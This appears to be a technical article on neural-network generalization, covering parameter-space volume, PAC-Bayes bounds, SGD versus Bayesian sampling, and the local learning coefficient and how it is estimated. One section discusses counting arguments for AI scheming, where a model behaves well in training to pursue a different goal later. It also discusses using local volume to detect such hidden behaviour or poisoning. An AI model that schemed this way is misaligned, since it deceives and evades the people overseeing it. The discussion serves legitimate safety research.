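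Rescaling a network doesn't change the volume of its function, because the volume already includes every parameter setting that computes that function. Changing the coordinates doesn't change the volume either, as long as the prior changes with them. For example, if a weight w is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 8, and the network shows some behaviour when w is below 1, that behaviour has a volume of 1/8. The cube root of the weight, v, runs from 0 to 2. In terms of v, the same prior has density 3v²/8, so the probability that v is below 1 is still 1/8. Treating all values of v as equally likely would wrongly give 1/2.

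The volume still depends on the prior. In the fruit model, we can draw both weights from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s, and keep only the draws that fit the training data almost exactly. The prediction for the red, hard fruit is w₁, which has mean ½ and standard deviation s/√2 among these draws.

| Standard deviation s of the prior | Share of fitting models that predict a ripeness above 1 |
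|---|---|
| 0.1 | less than one in a trillion |
| 1 | 24% |
| 10 | 47% |

Like relative flatness, volume distinguishes the fruit models only through a preference for some weights over others.

The choice of prior matters just as much in large models. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to the weights of pretrained language models and counted how often this improved accuracy on a task by a given margin. The share of perturbations that did so rose steadily as model size increased from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. In models of up to 8 billion parameters, a majority vote among the 50 best perturbed models mostly matched or beat standard fine-tuning methods, though part of the gain came from better formatting of the answers. If they had drawn all the weights at random instead of adding noise to pretrained ones, the chance of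 getting a working language model would have been extremely small.

### From volume to a bound on the error

A function with a large enough volume is guaranteed to have low error. Suppose f makes no mistakes on m training examples drawn independently from the same source. Zhang and colleagues use the bound

error of f ≤ [ln(1/P(f)) + ln(1/δ)] / m

This bound holds for all such functions at once with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training examples. It is a simple early form of the PAC-Bayes bounds ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct").

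The proof uses the fact that a function f with true error ε gets all m random examples right with probability (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). If ε is above the bound, this is less than δ·P(f). The volumes of all functions add up to 1, so the chance that any function fits all the examples but has error above the bound is at most δ. This is the counting argument from *Flat Minima*, with a volume of 2⁻ᵏ in place of a k-bit description.

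If a function with a volume P of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ fits 60,000 examples, its error is at most about 1.2% with 99% confidence (δ = 0.01). This bound is the sum of ln(1/P), which is 693.1, and ln(1/δ), which is 4.6, divided by 60,000. With only 1,000 examples, the same volume would give a bound of 70%, which is worse than the 50% error of random guessing between two classes. The guarantee holds only if researchers fix the prior before they see the labels, and it covers only new inputs from the same source.

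One reason simple functions have large volumes is that a big network has many ways to compute what a small one can. Suppose w units per layer are enough to compute a function, and the network has W. The weights into the w working units have to be about right, including near-zero weights from the idle units, but the weights into the idle units can take any value. The function therefore constrains about wW of the W² weights in each layer.

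In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) prove a bound on the error of randomly drawn deep ReLU networks. Suppose a network of width w and depth d closely matches the true function. Then a network of width W and depth D, drawn uniformly from all those that fit n training examples, has an error of at most about wdWD/n, ignoring constants and logarithms. With w = 10, d = 3, W = 1,000 and D = 10, the numerator is 300,000, while the large network has about 10 million weights. The theorem concerns random draws, so it doesn't show whether SGD favours the same functions.

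### Whether SGD finds the functions with large volumes

If we draw networks from the prior and keep only those that fit the training data, each fitting function f appears with probability P(f) divided by the sum of P over all fitting functions. These probabilities form the Bayesian posterior. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) compares this posterior with how often SGD finds each function.

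In their main experiment, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units to tell even digits from odd ones, using 10,000 MNIST images. They identified each function by its labels for 100 test images, which allows 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, functions. They ran SGD a million times, stopping each run after the first epoch with no training errors. Sampling random networks until one fit all 10,000 images would take too long, so they approximated the posterior with a Gaussian process, which describes random networks in the limit of infinitely wide layers, and drew a million samples from it.

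SGD and posterior sampling mostly found the same functions. A few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability under both methods, and a function's two probabilities were typically within a factor of ten of each other. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for posterior sampling. Mingard and colleagues also found strong correlations between the two sets of probabilities with other architectures, datasets and optimizers.

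This is good evidence that SGD and the posterior share a strong preference for functions that generalize, but the match is less detailed than it looks. Mingard and colleagues also found that mistakes on different test images were roughly independent, so a function's probability is approximately the product of separate probabilities, one for each image. Much of the agreement is therefore agreement about which of the 100 images are hard to classify.

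Randomizing 20% of the training labels also weakened the agreement between SGD and posterior sampling. SGD's average test error was 13.4%, against 5.8% for posterior sampling. The functions that both methods found made up 99.3% of the posterior but only 24.3% of the SGD runs. Training settings also matter. With the Adam optimizer, raising the batch size from 32 to 512 increased the test error from 1.13% to 2.67%. Volume can't explain this increase because the posterior doesn't depend on the batch size.

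Zhang and colleagues tested whether volume predicts test accuracy better than flatness does, again using Gaussian processes. They trained networks on 500 MNIST images or 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, plus varying numbers of wrongly labelled images, so that the networks fitted all the correct labels but generalized badly to varying degrees. The logarithm of the volume tracked test accuracy closely, and better than sharpness did. With Adam, or with an optimizer designed to find flat regions, flatness could stop correlating with accuracy even though volume still did. In their 1,000-epoch run described earlier, the volume stayed the same while sharpness kept falling.

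Volume clearly did better here. But the test was fairly easy, because wrong labels produce large differences in accuracy and probably also make the learned functions more complicated. Predicting the small differences between well-trained networks is harder.

### Networks found by guessing

In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) trained networks by random guessing instead of SGD. They drew every weight uniformly between −1 and 1, and repeated this until a network fitted the training data. They used LeNet, with over 10,000 parameters, on two-class versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10. The training sets had only 2 to 32 images, since a classifier that labels images by coin flips would get all 32 right about once in four billion tries.

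The guessed networks had about the same test accuracy as those trained with SGD. This led Chiang and colleagues to propose the volume hypothesis, that networks generalize because good solutions take up much more of parameter space than bad ones. They say in slides about the work that the comparison holds only between networks with similar training loss, after adjusting for the size of the weights. Without this restriction, SGD would do much better, because most guessed networks have a higher loss.

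Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that the starting weights had lowered SGD's test accuracy. Chiang's initialization, with weights between −1 and 1, gives LeNet very large outputs, so the loss and its gradient are close to zero as soon as the network labels the training images correctly, and training practically stops. They trained 2,000 networks on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With Chiang's initialization, SGD reached an average test accuracy of 83.6%, close to the 82.8% for guessing. With a standard initialization, it reached 96.3%. The change didn't affect guessing, because multiplying a layer's weights by a constant leaves these networks' labels the same.

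They also started SGD from guessed networks that already fitted all 16 images, and SGD improved the networks' test accuracy in almost every case. So in this setting, SGD tends towards functions that make up only a small share of the volume that fits the data.

Making the networks wider improved SGD's accuracy but barely improved guessing, so Peleg and Hein attribute the benefit of width to SGD. Adding layers made guessing worse, and made SGD worse or left it unchanged. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that in matrix factorization, where a product of matrices stands in for the network, guessing gets worse with width and better with depth. So the effect of depth on guessing seems to depend on the task.

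### Why SGD does not sample fairly

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, offer a useful way to frame the dispute. Let A and B be two regions of parameter space with equally low training loss, one that generalizes well and one that doesn't. Then

P(training ends in A) / P(training ends in B) = (volume of A / volume of B) × (density in A / density in B)

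where density means how often training ends in a region relative to its volume. If SGD sampled from the posterior, the density ratio would be 1. Scherlis and Belrose think this is probably false for real networks, but that volume could still dominate. If A's volume is 10⁵⁰ times B's and SGD favours B by a factor of 1,000, training will still almost always end in A. If A's volume is only 10 times B's, it will usually end in B.

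The experiments may disagree because they differ in how concentrated the volume is. With only 16 training images, many functions fit and none has an overwhelming share of the volume, so SGD's own bias has a large effect on which one it finds. Mingard and colleagues found that the posterior became more concentrated as they went from 1,000 to 20,000 training images, and that SGD matched it more closely. Random labels made the posterior less concentrated, and the match got worse.

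There are also theoretical reasons to doubt that SGD samples regions of parameter space in proportion to their posterior probability. Langevin dynamics does this in the long run by moving parameters downhill while adding random noise. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) notes that SGD would behave the same way if its gradient noise were the same everywhere and equally strong in every direction. In practice the noise is stronger in steep directions. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) shows that with suitable settings and a constant learning rate, SGD can approximate the posterior near an optimum. But this result doesn't establish which of several distant solutions SGD reaches.

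Even with ideal noise, the parameters would need an unrealistically long time to move between distant regions often enough to sample the posterior, and shorter runs can be far from it. Suppose a loss has curvature 1 in one direction and 10 in another, and the starting points are spread equally in both. After one unit of time, gradient descent without noise shrinks the spread to e⁻¹ of its starting value in the first direction and e⁻¹⁰ in the second, a ratio of about 8,100. Under the posterior with a broad prior, the ratio would be √10, about 3.2. Scherlis and Belrose therefore suggest that SGD may be roughly fair between separate low-loss regions, though not within one.

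Mingard and colleagues stopped most runs as soon as the training error reached zero, so slow wandering between solutions can't explain the agreement they found. They suggest instead that functions with larger volumes also have larger basins of attraction, so training reaches them from more starting points. This argument is heuristic and should work only when volumes differ enormously.

### Estimating the volume around a trained network

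Guessing can't measure the volumes of large networks. Scherlis and Belrose instead estimate the local volume around a single trained network. They move away from it in some direction until its predictions have changed by a set amount, usually an average KL divergence (a measure of the difference between two probability distributions) of 0.01 nats. If r(u) is the distance they can go in direction u, and the network has n parameters, the local volume without a prior is

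V = (volume of the unit ball) × (average of r(u)ⁿ over all directions u)

With a Gaussian prior, they also weight each point by its density.

The obvious estimate averages r(u)ⁿ over a sample of random directions. It is right on average, but Scherlis and Belrose report that it is almost always millions of orders of magnitude too small. For example, suppose the region is an ellipsoid in a million dimensions that extends a distance of 1 along half its axes and 100 along the others. Its volume is 10^1,000,000 times that of the unit ball. A random direction is a mixture of all the axes, and the short ones limit it to a distance of about 1.41, so the estimate is about 10^150,000, which is too small by about 850,000 orders of magnitude. The missing volume lies in directions so rare that no feasible sample would include one.

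Scherlis and Belrose sample flatter directions more often and correct for this in their volume estimate. They find these directions from the running average of squared gradients that Adam keeps for each weight. The chance of overestimating the volume by m orders of magnitude is at most 10⁻ᵐ, so they can take the larger of two estimates as the more accurate one. Their method gave clearly larger estimates than random directions did, but they don't know how far its estimates still fall below the true volume.

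For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimate that a random draw from its initialization distribution would land in this region about once in 10^360,000,000 tries. This corresponds to about 39 bits per parameter, although a computer can store each parameter in 32 bits. Either the estimated probability is still much too low, or the Gaussian prior gives very little probability to weights like those training produces.

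They also compared two image classifiers with 3.4 million parameters, trained on CIFAR-10. One was "poisoned" with the method Huang and colleagues used, which rewards wrong answers on a separate set of images. The poisoned network ended with a smaller local volume than the normal one, as the volume hypothesis predicts. The difference also appeared when they measured volume on ordinary training images, on which the two networks behaved alike. The poisoned network had the larger volume for much of training. Its volume fell below the normal network's after about 30,000 steps, when its validation loss also became much worse. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one kind of poisoning, and both volumes are lower bounds with unknown errors.

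### Counting arguments about scheming

An AI model is scheming if it behaves well in training only because this helps it pursue a different goal later. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) discusses a counting argument for expecting scheming. Many possible goals would give a model a reason to behave well in training, but only a few are the goals its developers intended. If models with any of these goals behave equally well, training seems more likely to produce a schemer. Carlsmith puts more weight on a looser version, in which the number of ways to scheme is a reason to take the possibility seriously, without assuming that each way is equally likely.

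In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks always overfit, since far more functions fit the training data but fail on new data than succeed on both. The experiment by Mingard and colleagues shows how misleading such a count can be. Of the 2¹⁰⁰ ways to label their test images, only 166,751 contain three mistakes or fewer, about one in 10²⁵, yet SGD usually found one of these.

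Defenders of the counting argument, such as Evan Hubinger, answer that we should count parameter settings, or programs weighted by their simplicity, instead of functions. The question is then whether schemers take up more of that space than models with the intended goals. For parameter settings, this means comparing volumes. There are arguments both ways. A schemer can have a very simple goal, because it can work out from almost any goal that it should behave well in training. But it also needs the machinery for that reasoning, which a model with the intended goals might not.

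Nobody has measured the volumes of parameter space that produce scheming and non-scheming models. Current methods can't, because they estimate the volume around a single network rather than the total volume of all networks that scheme. Researchers could train one model to scheme and another not to, then compare their local volumes, but the estimation errors might be larger than the difference. They would also need inputs on which the two models act differently, since by assumption the models look alike in training. For a fine-tuned model, a prior centred on the pretrained weights would be more relevant than the initialization distribution, and it could give a different answer. Even a reliable ratio of volumes would not show how strongly SGD favours one kind of model over the other.

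The existing measurements count against any argument that gives every function equal weight, but they don't show that scheming is unlikely. Scherlis and Belrose hope that local volume will eventually help detect scheming in a particular model. This may be easier, because hidden behaviour could make a model's local volume smaller than that of a comparable model without it, as poisoning did in their image classifier.

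## The learning coefficient and how it is estimated

Scherlis and Belrose estimate the size of a region at one chosen tolerance. The local learning coefficient (LLC) describes how quickly a low-loss region shrinks as the tolerance goes to zero. It comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models in which many parameter settings make the same predictions. Watanabe's original coefficient describes a whole model. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) adapted it to single solutions and proposed a way to estimate it in large networks.

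### How fast the low-loss region shrinks

Let L̄(θ) be a network's expected loss on fresh examples from the same source as its training data. Take a solution θ* at a local minimum of L̄, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby parameter settings whose expected loss is within ε of that minimum. When ε is small,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (−ln ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the LLC, and c is a constant. The multiplicity m is a whole number, and the logarithm drops out when m equals 1. A lower LLC means the region shrinks more slowly, which leaves more low-loss parameters at small tolerances.

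With one weight w and the loss w², the low-loss region is the interval from −√ε to √ε. Its length is 2ε^(1/2), so the LLC is 1/2. With the loss w⁴, the length is 2ε^(1/4), so the LLC is 1/4. The curvature of w⁴ at its minimum is zero, as it would be if the loss didn't depend on w at all. The LLC would be 0 for that constant loss, so the LLC distinguishes two cases that have the same Hessian at the minimum.

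In d dimensions, if the curvature is positive in every direction, the region is an ellipsoid whose axes all shrink in proportion to √ε. Its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2), so the LLC is d/2. The sizes of the curvatures affect only the constant c, so a narrow minimum and a broad one of this kind have the same LLC.

Lau and colleagues also describe the LLC as the number of extra bits needed to halve an already small error. For the loss w², halving ε shortens the interval where the loss is below ε by a factor of √2, so specifying a point in it takes half a bit more. This refines the bit count in *Flat Minima*, which depended on the chosen tolerance.

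In the two-weight network, the loss is ½(ab − 1)². The low-loss region between a = a₁ and a = a₂ is a strip along the valley, with area

2√(2ε) · ln(a₂/a₁)

This is proportional to ε^(1/2) on any stretch of the valley, so the LLC is 1/2 at (1, 1), at (10, 0.1) and at every other solution. It is also 1/2 if the target is 12 instead of 1, although the lowest trace then rises from 2 to 24. If the hidden unit instead raises its input to a power r of 2 or more, the LLC is still 1/2 for every non-zero target but drops to 1/(2r) for a target of zero (Graziani, 2026, *A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities*).

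The fruit models also have an LLC of ½ at every minimum, so the LLC can't distinguish (½, ½) from (1.5, −0.5). If the data source also produced hard red fruit, only one minimum would remain, with an LLC of 1. The LLC therefore depends on the data as well as on the network.

Lau and colleagues prove that a smooth, invertible change of coordinates leaves the LLC unchanged. Close to the solution, the change multiplies small volumes by a factor that stays between two positive constants, so it can alter c but not the exponent. Rescaling a ReLU network is a special case. The argument holds only in the limit of small ε, because the volume at any fixed ε changes.

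### The free energy expansion

The LLC matters in Bayesian learning because it determines how the posterior divides its probability among solutions. The posterior probability of a region U around θ* is proportional to

Z(U) = ∫ e^(−nL(θ)) φ(θ) dθ, over all θ in U

where n is the number of training examples, L is the training loss (the average negative log-probability of the correct answers) and φ is the density of the prior. The free energy is F = −ln Z, so a region with lower free energy is more probable. Watanabe's expansion for large n is

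F ≈ nL(θ*) + λ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n + terms that don't grow with n

The term nL(θ*) measures how badly the solution fits the data and grows in proportion to the number of examples. The term λ ln n is a penalty for having few good parameters nearby. With n examples, parameters whose excess loss is well above 1/n contribute little to the integral, so Z shrinks roughly like V(1/n), or n^(−λ). For the loss w² and a uniform prior, the integral of e^(−nw²) is √(π/n), and minus its logarithm is ½ ln n minus a constant. The multiplicity term is a small correction, since ln ln n is only 2.2 for 10,000 examples.

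If every curvature is positive, the remaining terms have a simple form:

F ≈ nL(θ*) + (d/2) ln n + ½ ln det H − ln φ(θ*) − (d/2) ln 2π

Here det H is the product of the curvatures. Ordinary sharpness enters only through the term ½ ln det H, which doesn't grow with the number of examples, n. Making one curvature 100 times larger adds ½ ln 100, or about 2.3, whatever n is.

The prior cancels the effect of changing coordinates. In the earlier cube-root example, writing w as v³ raises the curvature at w = 8 from 1 to 144, which adds ½ ln 144 = ln 12. The prior density in terms of v is larger by a factor of dw/dv = 12, which subtracts ln 12. If any curvature is zero, ln det H is minus infinity and the formula fails. Lau and colleagues therefore call this measure of flatness ill-defined for neural networks.

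*Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) gives the log posterior odds between two solutions as the gap in loss times n, plus the gap in LLC times ln n, where n is the number of examples. With 10,000 examples and equal loss, an LLC gap of 1/2 gives odds of √10,000, or 100 to 1, in favour of the solution with the lower LLC. With equal LLCs, a loss gap of 0.001 per example gives odds of e¹⁰, or about 22,000 to 1, in favour of the solution with the lower loss.

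The two effects can also work against each other. Suppose one solution has a loss 0.001 higher than another's but an LLC 1/2 lower. The posterior puts more weight on it up to about 4,200 examples, and more on the better-fitting solution after that. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, describe such a switch as a phase transition. They stress that it happens as the dataset grows, whereas grokking happens during training on a fixed dataset. Wang and Murfet add that it is still a hypothesis that SGD agrees with the posterior.

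Terms that don't grow with n can still be large. If one network has a million positive curvatures, each twice as large as its counterpart in another network, ½ ln det H differs by about 347,000. At 10,000 examples, the LLCs would have to differ by about 37,600 to outweigh this. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* raises the general objection that the large-data approximation can be very far off for finite datasets in high-dimensional systems such as neural networks.

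An objection in the same post is that Watanabe's expansion assumes an exact singularity. For example, the loss w⁴ + 10⁻⁶w² has an LLC of exactly 1/2, because the quadratic term is larger when |w| is below 0.001. But the excess loss in that range is only about 10⁻¹², so at any realistic number of examples the posterior behaves as though the loss were w⁴, with an LLC of 1/4. In such cases, an approximate coefficient describes learning better than the exact one.

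### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

In a large network, nobody can measure V(ε) directly at a series of tolerances. Lau and colleagues instead let the parameters wander randomly near the solution and measure how much the loss rises. They start from a trained network θ* and define a probability distribution over nearby parameters:

p(θ) ∝ exp( −nβL(θ) − (γ/2)‖θ − θ*‖² )

This is a tempered posterior, in which β = 1/ln n weakens the influence of the data. The term with γ acts like a spring that holds the parameters near θ*. The estimate is

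λ̂ = nβ · (average of L(θ) under this distribution − L(θ*))

For the loss w² without the spring, the distribution is normal with variance 1/(2nβ). The average loss is therefore 1/(2nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives the correct value of 1/2. For w⁴, the average loss is 1/(4nβ), so the same multiplication gives 1/4.

To draw samples from the distribution, they use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is SGD with added noise. Each step is

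θ ← θ − (s/2)·[nβ∇L_batch(θ) + γ(θ − θ*)] + noise

where s is the step size, L_batch is the loss on a small random batch, and the noise in each parameter is normal with variance s. They discard the early samples, average the loss over the rest, and subtract the loss at θ*.

The person running the estimator has to choose the step size, the strength of the spring, the batch size, the number of steps and how many early samples to discard. Lau and colleagues found that the step size matters most. If it is too small, the parameters don't have time to spread out and the estimate is too low. If it is too large, the estimate can be too high or the calculation can diverge. They recommend computing how often an exact sampler would accept SGLD's steps and aiming for an acceptance rate of 90% to 95%.

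They also advise plotting the loss during sampling, because even a slow upward slope at the end can mean a serious underestimate. In several experiments they discarded the first 90% of each run. A weak spring may let the parameters escape to a region with lower loss, which can make the estimate negative, although a true LLC can't be. Too strong a spring outweighs the effect of the loss. For difficult cases they suggest keeping γ between 1 and 10. Scherlis and Belrose note that SGLD may need many epochs to settle, while their volume estimate needs few samples and can be used far from a minimum.

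### Whether the estimate is still invariant

The true LLC doesn't depend on coordinates, but the spring measures ordinary distance between weights, so the estimate can. In a direction with curvature c, perfect sampling would contribute

½ · nβc / (nβc + γ)

to the estimate. Curvatures far above γ/(nβ) contribute about 1/2, and those far below it contribute almost nothing. With 10,000 examples and γ = 1, the dividing line is a curvature of about 0.0009. The table shows what the estimator would give with 10,000 examples and perfect sampling.

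| Loss near the minimum | True LLC | Estimate with γ = 1 | Estimate with γ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½w² | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| ½w², described by v = 100w | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.0005 |
| w⁴ | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

The first two rows describe the same minimum in different units, but with γ = 1 their estimates differ by a factor of ten. The two-weight network is less sensitive because its curvature across the valley can't fall below 2. With γ = 100, its estimate is about 0.48 at (1, 1) and 0.50 at (10, 0.1). As n grows, the dividing line moves towards zero and these differences disappear. Lau and colleagues conjecture that, for suitable γ, the version with the spring converges to the true LLC, but they haven't proved it.

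They tested invariance by rescaling two layers of a small ReLU network by factors spanning eight orders of magnitude. Plain SGLD would have needed impractically small steps, so they gave each layer its own step size, set by hand from the known rescaling factor. The estimate stayed the same, which shows that the estimator can give invariant results when the rescaling is known. They note that in practice the sampler would have to learn suitable step sizes itself.

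The finite settings also affect how to interpret the size of an estimate. For a network with about 1.9 million parameters trained on MNIST, Lau and colleagues report an LLC on the order of 1,000. They used γ = 100 and 60,000 examples, so directions with curvatures well below 0.02 counted for little. They also ran SGLD for only 400 steps of size 10⁻⁵. In that time the noise would move a weight by about 0.06, which is less than the spread of about 0.1 that the spring alone would allow. The true exponent could therefore be considerably larger than the estimate.

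### Checks against known values

An exact calculation requires new coordinates u₁, …, u_d in which the excess loss is a product of powers, u₁^(2k₁) ⋯ u_d^(2k_d), times a nonzero factor. The change of coordinates multiplies volumes by a similar product with exponents h₁, …, h_d, and the LLC is the smallest value of (h_j + 1)/(2k_j) over all coordinates in all the patches needed. For x² + y², substituting x = u and y = uv gives u²(1 + v²) and multiplies areas by |u|. Here k = 1 and h = 1 for u, so the LLC is 1, as expected for two positive curvatures. Heisuke Hironaka proved that suitable coordinates exist, but finding them is usually impractical.

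Deep linear networks are an exception, because Miki Aoyagi found a formula for the lowest LLC among their solutions. By this formula, adding parameters can lower the LLC. Suppose the target has 10 inputs and 10 outputs but depends on only five independent combinations of the inputs. A single layer has 100 weights and an LLC of 50. Two layers of the same width have 200 weights and a lowest LLC of 47, and three have 300 weights and a lowest LLC of 46.

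Lau and colleagues tested their estimator on randomly generated deep linear networks with about 1,000 to 100 million parameters. The estimates followed Aoyagi's formula closely across this range. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, point out that the formula gives the lowest LLC among all solutions, which is only a lower bound on the LLC of the solution being measured. They therefore generated solutions whose own LLC they could calculate exactly.

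They also explain why theory doesn't guarantee that SGLD will converge in these networks. The standard proofs assume that the gradient grows at most linearly with distance. In a deep linear network with N layers, the loss is a polynomial of degree 2N, so with two layers the gradient can grow like the cube of the distance. For example, if the loss is ¼w⁴ and the learning rate is 0.01, gradient descent moves toward zero when w is small, but once w exceeds about 14, each step lands further from zero than the last. Random noise can eventually push a sampler into such a region.

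Hitchcock and Hoogland compared five samplers. On networks with about 10 million parameters, plain SGLD could estimate the LLC correctly on average, but only at step sizes where many of its runs diverged. Versions based on the optimizers RMSProp and Adam, which adapt the step size to each weight, were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and ranked solutions by LLC more reliably.

The errors also depended on the kind of solution. In smaller networks, plain SGLD was accurate at typical solutions but underestimated the LLC at the most degenerate ones. The RMSProp and Adam versions systematically overestimated it at typical solutions, which Hitchcock and Hoogland cannot explain. So when two solutions get different estimates, part of the difference may come from the sampler. Hitchcock and Hoogland could test typical solutions only in networks with up to about 10,000 parameters, because calculating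 the exact LLC becomes too slow in larger ones.

They then estimated the LLC of individual attention heads in a four-layer language model, where the true values are unknown. Unlike plain SGLD, the RMSProp version gave consistent results over training. When the step size was too large, the RMSProp version failed visibly, while plain SGLD could return plausible but wrong numbers.

Deep linear networks also lack some kinds of singularity. At each of their solutions, the LLC is half the number of independent conditions that nearby solutions must satisfy. In general, half that number is only an upper limit on the LLC. For the loss w⁴, there is one condition, w = 0, so the limit is 1/2, but the LLC is 1/4. Success on deep linear networks therefore doesn't show that the estimator would work for minima of this kind.

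New exact results could fill some of these gaps. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) gives the first algorithm that finds the LLC for any polynomial loss with two parameters. The algorithm plots the exponents of each term as a point, so x² + y⁴ gives (2, 0) and (0, 4). The line between these points meets the diagonal at (4/3, 4/3), and the LLC is the reciprocal of 4/3, or 3/4.

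Sometimes the algorithm has to change coordinates first. In the fruit model, the loss is 2.5(x + y)², where x and y are the weights' offsets from a solution. Using the terms x², xy and y² directly would give an incorrect LLC of 1. Replacing x + y with a single variable gives the correct value of 1/2. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues suggest using values computed this way to calibrate samplers. They also found two-parameter networks with repeated weights in which adding layers lowers the LLC.

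Cullen and colleagues derived a formula for networks with one hidden layer whose K units square their inputs. With d inputs and p outputs, and not too many units, the LLC at a typical solution is

λ = K(d + p − 1)/2

Each unit has d + p weights, and rescaling makes one direction in weight space redundant. For addition modulo 97, with 194 inputs and 97 outputs, each unit adds 145 to the LLC. Solutions that use fewer distinct units have a lower LLC.

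*Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) covers a wider range of activation functions but gives only an upper bound on the LLC. The bound equals the known exact values for networks with one input and can be too high for networks with more. It is still useful for checking a sampler, because an estimate clearly above the bound must be wrong.

Exact LLC values are not available for ordinary image classifiers, so Lau and colleagues compare estimates made with the same sampler settings. In ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all led to lower estimates and higher test accuracy. Stronger weight decay also lowered the estimate, whereas Granziol found that weight decay raised the largest Hessian eigenvalue. As in many studies of sharpness, the training settings could have affected the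 LLC and test accuracy separately.

### Compression

The LLC should also be related to how far a network can be compressed. A two-part code sends the parameters with limited precision, then uses the network's predictions to encode the data more briefly. With n examples, it makes sense to store the parameters precisely enough to keep the excess loss near 1/n. By Lau and colleagues' bit count, this takes about λ log₂ n bits, where λ is the LLC. For 1,000 parameters and 10,000 examples, that is about 6,600 bits if every curvature is positive, but about 660 if the LLC is 50.

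*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) extends the minimum description length principle to models with degenerate solutions. It proves that there is a two-part code whose excess length depends on the LLC when the dataset is large, then uses this result to study how LLC estimates relate to practical compression methods.

The LLC can't correspond exactly to a practical method. If the method rounds every weight to the same fixed grid, the result depends on the scale of the weights. In the two-weight network, b can move by about 0.014 at (1, 1) but only by about 0.0014 at (10, 0.1) before the excess loss reaches 1/10,000, even though the LLC is the same at both points.

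### Skalse's criticism

Even a perfect estimate of the LLC might not explain why neural networks generalize. *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (Skalse, 2023) argues that singular learning theory does not explain this. The theory proves that the posterior favours low-LLC solutions, but not that those solutions compute functions that do well on real data. Whether they do depends on the prior and on how the architecture turns parameters into functions, which the general theory barely addresses. Skalse gives the example of a 15-parameter model that learns polynomials, in which the function with the lower LLC is intuitively the less plausible guess.

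In response, Lau and colleagues constructed a simpler example with one weight between 0 and 1:

f(x) = w⁸ f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸) f₂(x)

Here f₁ is a simple function, such as one that returns its input unchanged, and f₂ is a table of random values. If f₁ is the correct function, the best weight is w = 1, where the loss is quadratic and the LLC is 1/2. If f₂ is correct, the best weight is w = 0, where the loss grows like w¹⁶ and the LLC is 1/16. This model can therefore represent the random table more easily than the simple function. Lau and colleagues agree with Skalse that a bias towards low LLC can't by itself explain why networks prefer simple functions. They add that the example is contrived, because the weights of a real network define an algorithm instead of mixing two ready-made functions.

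A theorem of Watanabe's links the LLC to generalization. For Bayesian predictions, the expected excess loss on fresh data is about λ/n, or 0.005 per example if λ is 50 and n is 10,000. Here λ is the coefficient for the correct function, so the theorem predicts good generalization only if the architecture can represent that function with a low LLC. Skalse calls the bound "a kind of Bayesian sleight of hand" because it measures success relative to the model's built-in biases.

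In the comments on Skalse's post, a researcher in the field distinguished the question of how models with so many parameters can generalize at all from that of why neural networks do so on real data. He thought the theory came close to answering the first question, provided that its large-data limit and Bayesian assumptions are good enough in practice. He conceded that it is far from answering the second, but thought it made progress by reducing that question to why networks have low learning coefficients on natural datasets. Skalse accepted that this reduction is valuable but thought that studying the map from parameters to functions was more promising.

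Liam Carroll, who had written an introduction to the theory, replied that the polynomial example was pathological and that the LLC probably tracks simplicity reasonably well in practice. Skalse agreed that a low LLC almost certainly goes with simplicity in neural networks, but said that the theory doesn't explain why. In a comment, Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, attributed much of the dispute to a gap between what people want from the theory and what it currently shows. Skalse and the researcher both expected the theory to be more useful for understanding abrupt changes during training than for explaining generalization.

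## Which algorithm a small transformer learns

If training favours solutions with a low LLC, the LLC should predict which solution a network reaches when several fit the training data equally well. Researchers can test this on small transformers by building a dataset that two known rules fit perfectly, then checking which rule each network learned.

### The bracket task

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained transformers to classify strings of up to 40 round brackets as correct or incorrect. Let o(j) and c(j) be the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first j brackets of a string of length n. Two rules are possible:

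Equal-Count: o(n) = c(n)

Nested: o(n) = c(n), and o(j) ≥ c(j) for every j

Both rules accept "(())" and reject "((()". They disagree about ")(", which has equal counts but closes a bracket before opening one. Li and colleagues left all such strings out of the 200,000 training examples, so both rules label the training data perfectly. Accuracy on the excluded strings shows which rule a network learned. A network that accepts them all follows Equal-Count and scores 0%, and one that rejects them all follows Nested and scores 100%.

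The 270 trained networks differed in depth, number of attention heads, weight decay, initial weights and data order. All reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the kind seen in training. On the excluded strings, 66 scored 0%, 28 scored at least 90%, and the rest fell in between. Eighteen single-layer networks classified the excluded strings by their first bracket alone, although this shortcut would have failed on the training data.

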